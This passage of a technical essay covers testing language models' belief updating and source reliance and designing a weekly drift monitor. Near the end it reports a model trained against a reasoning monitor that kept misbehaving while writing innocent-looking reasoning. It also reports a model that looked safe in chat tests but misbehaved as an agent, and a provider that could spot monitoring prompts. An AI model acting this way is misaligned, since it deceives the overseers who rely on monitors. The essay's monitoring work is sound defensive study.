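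$$E[b_{t+1} \mid b_t] = b_t$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models for this property and found violations in simple artificial tasks.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a regression. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, debates from an online forum and decisions on scientific papers, while another language model rated the belief expressed at different points in the text. They then fitted

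$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{earlier}} + \varepsilon$$

and called $\beta_1$ the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instruction. The average was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the forum debates. A score of 0.10 means that a belief of 0.8 should end up 0.05 further above its starting point than a belief of 0.3. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

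A positive score can come from sound reasoning as well as from entrenchment. The martingale property holds on average over the outcomes the believer expects, whereas the regression averages over what actually happened. Suppose a model starts out too cautious and gives a probability of 0.6 to answers that are right 90% of the time. Sound reasoning should then push high beliefs up and low ones down, and the score will be positive. For forecasts, the evidence favors He and colleagues' interpretation, because scores further from zero accompanied less accurate predictions, and sound corrections should have made predictions more accurate. They found no such link for decisions on papers, and the forum debates have no correct answers to compare with.

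The score also misses some predictable changes. If every conversation raised the probability of 30 April by 0.10, whatever its starting value, the direction of the change would be completely predictable, but the slope $\beta_1$ would be zero. The change would appear only in the constant $\beta_0$, so a tester looking for drift has to check both the slope and the constant. A model whose probabilities never change also passes the test, even if it ignores every document. He et al. studied only the models' own reasoning, not their response to new outside evidence.

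Errors in measuring beliefs also create violations. If one reading is too high, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a predictable fall in belief. Suppose true beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. A perfect Bayesian would get a score of about −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01), or −0.2. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain the positive scores, and may have made them too small. They could instead come from a judge that regularly mistakes a confident conclusion for a stronger belief.

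A related test measures how much beliefs move in total. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proved that a Bayesian's beliefs should on average move exactly as much as their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and the uncertainty of a belief $b$ is $b(1-b)$. A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again has a movement of 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, but its uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. One such sequence could happen by chance, so *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how to test the average difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty over many sequences, without knowing how the evidence came about.

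This suits long conversations, where an assistant might waver between two dates without learning anything. But measurement error accumulates. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied both tests to language models, notes that random error with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $2\sigma^2$ to the movement at every step but cancels out when calculating the fall in uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.05, forty turns would add 0.20, which is most of the 0.25 that a belief starting at 0.5 could justifiably move on average.

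Reading the answer probabilities directly avoids most of this error. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Drift to Coherence*, where Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in the context. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the average probabilities should have stayed the same, but they shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers before settling. Starting with five answers that the model had given in separate sessions removed most of the early shift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The researchers also say that they tested only whether the model is consistent with itself, which it can be even if it settles on a wrong answer.

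The most useful version of the test for the expenses assistant uses forty turns about parking and travel, which contain no information about the deadline. If the probability of 30 April rises on average over many such conversations, the change was predictable and the evidence doesn't justify it.

### A forecaster who believes in a river spirit

These tests don't settle what a track record is evidence of. In Guan's main experiment, two people in an invented village, Oren and Teo, predict the river's level every week. One is right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then gives an opinion about what caused an event in the village, such as whether a fever came from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. Six models rated how likely each explanation was, from 0 to 100.

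The table shows how many points more an explanation received when it came from the better forecaster. In the last two columns, the models answered as lifelong residents of a village where people take spirits to exist:

| Model | Natural cause | Spirits | Natural cause, as resident | Spirits, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
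| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five models relied more on the forecaster about goat pens because of the forecaster's good record on the river, but hardly more about spirits. This could be good judgment, since someone who predicts the river well is probably a careful observer, and careful observation helps explain why goats and people fall ill. It doesn't help with spirits, which nobody can observe. Children similarly don't assume that an expert in one field knows about another.

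One can also see it as bias against spiritual claims, with the five models discounting whoever makes them. The village log contains no evidence that either forecaster knows anything about fevers, so if a record counts only for the subject it covers, it should support neither explanation. Llama came closest to this, since it used the record for new river forecasts and almost nothing else. If the record instead measures general care and honesty, it should count for both explanations.

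A third explanation is that the ratings started too low to move much. Without anyone's endorsement, the models rated the spiritual claims between 0 and 7, where the same shift in log-odds changes a rating by far fewer points than it would near the middle of the scale. The resident version tests this explanation because it raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap disappeared in Qwen, so the low starting point probably caused it there, but it remained in Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek.

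When the better forecaster claimed to hear from a river spirit instead of reading a marked post, all six models gave the same record less weight for natural causes. In Claude Sonnet, the difference between the forecasters fell from 22.9 to 7.9 points. This looks like prejudice against a belief, because the forecasts were equally accurate with either explanation, although someone who misunderstands their own success may misjudge other causes too.

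Guan also tried a forecaster who relied on intuition. Haiku and Qwen penalized intuition at least as much as the spirit, so they may penalize any method that nobody can check. GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalized the spirit more than intuition.

Sonnet's answers as a resident support the more favorable interpretation. When the better forecaster credited the river spirit, that forecaster's advantage on spiritual claims rose from 2.0 to 20.8 points, while the rating of claims without an endorsement stayed at about 43. Sonnet seems to have counted the forecaster's record once the forecaster's method connected it to spirits. No other model did this clearly, and each gave only one answer per prompt in this version. DeepSeek's answers are hard to defend under either interpretation, because it gave the better river forecaster an advantage of 31.5 points on real-world religious claims but only 5.8 on claims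 about spirits in the forecaster's own village.

Human judgment doesn't provide a neutral standard either. In a 2022 study by Hoogeveen and colleagues, people from 24 countries found obscure spiritual statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. When Guan gave the same statements to the six models, they usually rated the spiritual leader higher. The statements were deliberately meaningless, so neither preference is correct. A new version that moved closer to the human ratings would be more like people, but not necessarily better at judging sources.

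Suppose the next version of one of these models gives the forecaster's record equal weight on questions about goat pens and about spirits. People who think the record measures general reliability will call this an improvement, while those who think it measures knowledge of rivers will call it a loss of discernment. A monitor can detect the change, but the developer has to decide beforehand what a track record should count as evidence of.

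Guan proposes an experiment that could at least show which rule a model follows. In an invented world, one person earns a track record by predicting events with natural causes and another by predicting events with spiritual ones. The models initially rate both kinds of claim as equally plausible. A model that judges relevance should give each person more weight within their own field. A model that is biased against spiritual claims should give little weight to the second person's record, even on spiritual events.

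## Running the measurements as a monitor

Testing the expenses assistant once shows how it weighs its sources on that day. To detect drift, the developer has to repeat the test on a schedule and decide beforehand how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Researchers have published most of the parts of such a monitor, but I have not found a deployed system that combines them to track source reliance, so the procedure described here is a proposal. Companies may run such a system without publishing it.

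### From test items to an alarm

The developer writes a few hundred test items about invented companies and keeps the wording fixed. In each item, two sources give different deadlines, and the developer swaps their track records. The swap effect is the average change in the assistant's choices. The developer can use a second group of items to measure how much deleting the policy document lowers the log-odds of the date it gives.

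To set the baseline, the developer runs all the items at least twice on the first day. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing two such runs a null test, because the true difference is zero. Kaplan's instrument measures traits such as self-interest, not source reliance, but the same procedure works for both. With 30 questions in six wordings each, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Moving a model to a different rented server also changed the results by up to about 3 points, so the developer should run the old and new versions on the same server where possible.

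The monitor should raise an alarm only when a change is too large to be due to chance and large enough to matter. The developer then reruns the items, applies the controls for rival explanations and decides whether the change is an improvement.

An unchanged average can hide changes in individual items. If 30 of 300 items begin to respond to the track records and another 30 stop, the swap effect stays the same. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language model systems safely, therefore proposes counting the share of requests on which two versions produce different outcomes:

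$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome of version $t$ on request $x$. In the example, $D$ is 60/300, or 20%. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests alongside the permanent one.

If the assistant replies in free text, the developer may need a second language model to judge the replies, whose provider can change it without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of 200 items that people have already scored and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. A change in the assistant can't affect these old items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li tested the method by telling the judge to score more strictly. With a long waiting period before attributing a change to the assistant, the method did so wrongly in 10 of 120 runs on one dataset and in none of 120 on another. With only 50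 items and less frequent rescoring, an artificial change in the judge led to the wrong verdict in 48 of 60 runs. Multiple-choice items avoid the problem because a short program can score them.

The deployed tools most similar to this procedure track something other than reliance on sources. *PRISM* (2026) describes a tool for company chatbots that reruns its whole test suite every day and counts a newly failed test as drift. The monitor described next checks for any change in a model's output.

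### Access and cost

| Measure | What the tester needs | Work per item |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping records or names | Replies | 2 answers, or 4 with both orders |
| Deleting each of $n$ parts | Probability of a given answer | $n + 1$ runs |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer | 32 runs or more |
| AT2 | Attention shares | 1 run, after training |
| Probe for context or memory | Hidden states | 1 run, after training |

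A tester who sees only the replies can also measure the effect of a deletion by asking the same question many times. This works well for large effects. If deleting the policy lowers the probability of 31 March from 0.80 to 0.10, fewer than ten replies each with and without the policy are usually enough to reveal the drop. To detect a drop from 0.80 to 0.75 in four out of five attempts (80% power), the tester needs about 1,100 replies of each kind. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, performs this type of calculation. A tester with access to token probabilities doesn't need to repeat the question.

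Few services provide that access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports sending requests to every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A date that has become unlikely may be missing from this list, so single-letter answers are safer than written dates.

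Deletion takes a lot of computation when the context is long. Liu and colleagues estimate that a model with $P$ parameters needs about $2PT$ arithmetic operations to read $T$ tokens. If the context has $n$ parts of equal length, leave-one-out runs the model $n$ times, each time removing one part and reading the remaining $n - 1$. Without shortcuts, this takes about $n - 1$ times as much computation as reading the context once, which is twice as much for three documents and 41 times as much for 42 sentences.

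Swap tests are affordable for most companies. Suppose a test has 300 items, each with two arrangements of the records and two orders, and each prompt has 1,000 tokens. At the prices in Chauvin and colleagues, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, one run of 1,200 prompts with short answers costs less than $4. Weekly runs would cost about $190 a year. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the yearly cost rises to about $940.

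Chauvin and colleagues built a much cheaper monitor that checks only whether a model has changed. It sends the model the single letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log-probabilities of the most likely tokens between two periods. Hourly checks cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. In tests on small open-weight models, it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so it is unknown how many were real.

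This monitor can't show whether a source weight changed, or even whether the change was in the model or in the server software. But when it detects a change, the developer could run the full reliance test early. The weekly test would still be necessary, because a one-letter prompt can't reveal a change in the search program. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, retrieval, tools, user feedback and policy as places where drift can start.

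### How many items are enough

A swap effect is the difference between two proportions, for example the share of choices for the later deadline before and after the swap. If both proportions are near 0.5 and independent, each has a variance of $0.25/n$ with $n$ items, so the swap effect has a variance of $0.5/n$. The difference between the effects in March and September has a variance of $1/n$, and the 95% margin is

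$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 300 items the margin is 11 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,540 items. A true change of 11 points would exceed the 11-point margin only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured change smaller as larger. For a true change to be detected 80% of the time, Kaplan's figure is 2.8 standard errors, which is 16 points with 300 items.

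The calculation treats the results from the two dates as unrelated, although they come from the same items. An item that the assistant finds easy in March will usually be easy in September too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing the results item by item, which subtracts this shared part:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

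In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), pairing reduces the variance by a third. The reduction can be much larger when a model nearly always repeats its choices. In the two larger Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues reran, only 0.4% of choices changed at random between runs. At that rate, an item with two prompts contributes a variance of about 2 × 0.004 = 0.008, and the margin for 300 items shrinks from 11 points to 1. This smaller margin applies only to the test items, and a margin for all the questions employees might ask would also have to include differences between items.

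Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be similar, so six rewordings don't count as six independent items. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, 300 such prompts would give only as much precision as 100 independent ones. Kaplan therefore calculates the margins by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, instead of single prompts.

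### Testing every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one out of twenty cases when nothing has changed. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93,$$

and the expected number is 2.6. If the monitor tracks five features separately, it will produce about 13 false alarms a year. Real weekly tests aren't fully independent, because they all use the same baseline. If the baseline happened to come out too high, many weeks in a row will look like a decline. Repeating the baseline run reduces this risk.

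The simplest correction is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. With 52 tests, the level for each is about 0.1%, and the unpaired margin for 300 items grows from 11 points to 19, so the monitor would miss many real changes.

Sequential tests control false alarms over the whole period and let the developer check after every answer. One common design treats the test as a bet. The monitor starts with 1 unit of play money and bets that the assistant has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. Suppose the assistant followed the better track record in 80% of the items at the baseline. For each randomly drawn item, the monitor multiplies its money by 0.9 if the assistant follows the better record and by 1.4 if it doesn't. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits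 the chance that the amount $W_t$ ever reaches a high value:

$$\Pr\left(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm goes off when the money reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the assistant now follows the better record only half the time, the money grows by about 12% per item and reaches 20 after roughly 26 items. This bet detects only a decline, so the monitor needs a second bet to detect an increase.

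Li compared a betting test with the common practice of repeating an ordinary test on the most recent data whenever a new result arrives. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, the ordinary test gave a false alarm in 75% and 67% of runs, compared with 3% for the betting test.

A developer may not want an alarm for every tiny change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ by dividing each multiplier by $e^{\varepsilon}$. This reduces each multiplier by about 5% when $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the bettor can profit only if the change is larger than the tolerance. Without any tolerance, the test detected almost 80% of the least altered models in a set of fine-tuned models, using up to 2,000 responses, and gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. The test needs only scored responses, although Richter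 and colleagues scored toxicity and translation quality, not reliance on sources.

A developer who runs a monitor indefinitely may prefer to limit how often false alarms occur. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes tests that, with a threshold of $1/\alpha$, guarantee an average of at least $1/\alpha$ observations before a false alarm. With one observation a week and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is at least 100 weeks on average.

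### Reliability scores outside the model

The weights a model gives its sources are implicit, so a developer can only estimate them. Some systems from 2026 also store explicit scores outside the model, one for each type of source. A developer can read and edit these scores, and a log of them records every change without sampling error.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses such scores in a program that searches 120 health documents. The program multiplies each document's similarity to the question by the score of its source type. A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 and a score of 0.50 gets 0.40, so it ranks below a government report with a similarity of 0.50 and a score of 0.90, which gets 0.45.

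After each query, the program can update the score $\lambda$ of a source type $s$:

$$\lambda_{t+1}(s) = \text{clip}(\lambda_t(s) + 0.05\,\delta_t,\ 0.10,\ 1.00)$$

The feedback $\delta_t$ is +0.3 for a relevant type, −0.5 for a deliberately misleading document and −0.1 otherwise, and "clip" keeps the score between 0.10 and 1.00. In the simulation, the feedback came from an answer key that a real system wouldn't have. The scores moved as follows over ten queries:

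| Source type | Start | After ten queries |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| Organization reports | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Blogs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| User posts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AI-generated text | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The scores of the last three types never changed because none of their documents reached the top five results, and only those results receive feedback. A source with a low score therefore gets no feedback that could raise it, so the blogs' score would stay low even if they became excellent. A developer could fix this by regularly retrieving a few low-ranked documents and checking them without showing them to users.

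No score fell in the simulation either, so it doesn't show how the rule handles a source that gets worse. The formula suggests that the rule would respond slowly. Each misleading document lowers the score by 0.025, so it would take 20 of them to bring the score for government sources from 0.995 down to the level of blogs.

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) keeps more detailed scores for a group of language models that answer questions together. For each model, it stores a table of how often the model gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. It re-estimates the tables from new questions with known answers and raises an alarm if they have changed more than chance would explain. When a change in behavior affected a fifth of the new questions, the tables moved by 0.074, compared with 0.033 from chance alone. When it affected a tenth, they moved by only 0.036, so a change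 of that size could go unnoticed. The tables track how reliable each source is, which helps a developer judge whether a change in that source's weight is justified.

Explicit scores can also be poorly justified. *CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system for agents that assigns fixed reliability weights to different records of a conversation. On one benchmark, a turn of the original dialogue gets 0.72, a summary of the session 0.82 and a short observation drawn from the conversation 0.95. The paper describes these values as rules of thumb, not probabilities of being correct. Still, it is odd to trust a summary more than the dialogue it summarizes, since the summary can add errors but no new evidence about what people said. With these weights, accuracy on another benchmark rose from 78.4% to 79.6%, a gain of only six questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

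A source's explicit score doesn't determine the implicit weight the model gives it. In the health search program, the scores affect only which documents the search returns. If the expenses assistant receives both the current policy and the old web page, it can still follow the web page, however low that page's score. The developer therefore has to test the assistant even if the scores outside it never change.

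### When the items stop measuring reliance

Test items may differ from the questions people ask. Kaplan had two language models rate how much the questions looked like tests, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. The more test-like questions didn't show more or less drift than the others, which is mildly reassuring. But nearly all the questions looked like tests, and Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison.

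The test settings can also differ from the deployed ones. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it scored 1.2 points lower on declining unnecessary power and resources than a version trained only on good advice, a difference too small to detect. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. Nobody has shown the same for source weights, but a developer who tests with reasoning and deploys without it could miss a change. Test items based on real employee questions, run with the deployed settings, would reduce both problems.

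Each weekly run also sends the test items to the provider, so they may end up in the training data of a later version of the model. If the model memorizes one answer to each item, it will give that answer whichever source has the better record, and the swap effect will fall to zero. The monitor would then show a loss of sensitivity to track records that exists only on the test. If the model instead learns the desired answer to both versions of each item, the swap effect will look perfect. There is no direct evidence that this has happened to tests of source reliance. Running a fresh set of items with the same structure would help reveal it, because only the results for the old items should change.

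Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could also evade monitoring deliberately, by recognizing monitoring requests and answering only those consistently. A prompt consisting of the letter "x" is easy to recognize. They think the damage to a provider's reputation would deter this.

Training a model against the measure creates a more serious problem. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized a model whenever another model found signs of misbehavior in its written reasoning. The penalized model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent. Kaplan also cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Neither experiment concerned source weights, but a developer who rewards a model for a large swap effect could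 get a similar result. The model might learn to follow a record written as "seven of eight" and still ignore one described in ordinary prose.

Choosing among prompts can bias a measurement even when nobody trains the model. *PRISM* automatically revises a chatbot's prompt after a failed test and offers the new version to the operator. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the best result will be about 5.6 points too high on average, purely by chance. A second set of items, not used for training or choosing prompts, would give an unbiased result for the chosen prompt. The developer would have to replace that set once its results began to influence the next revision.
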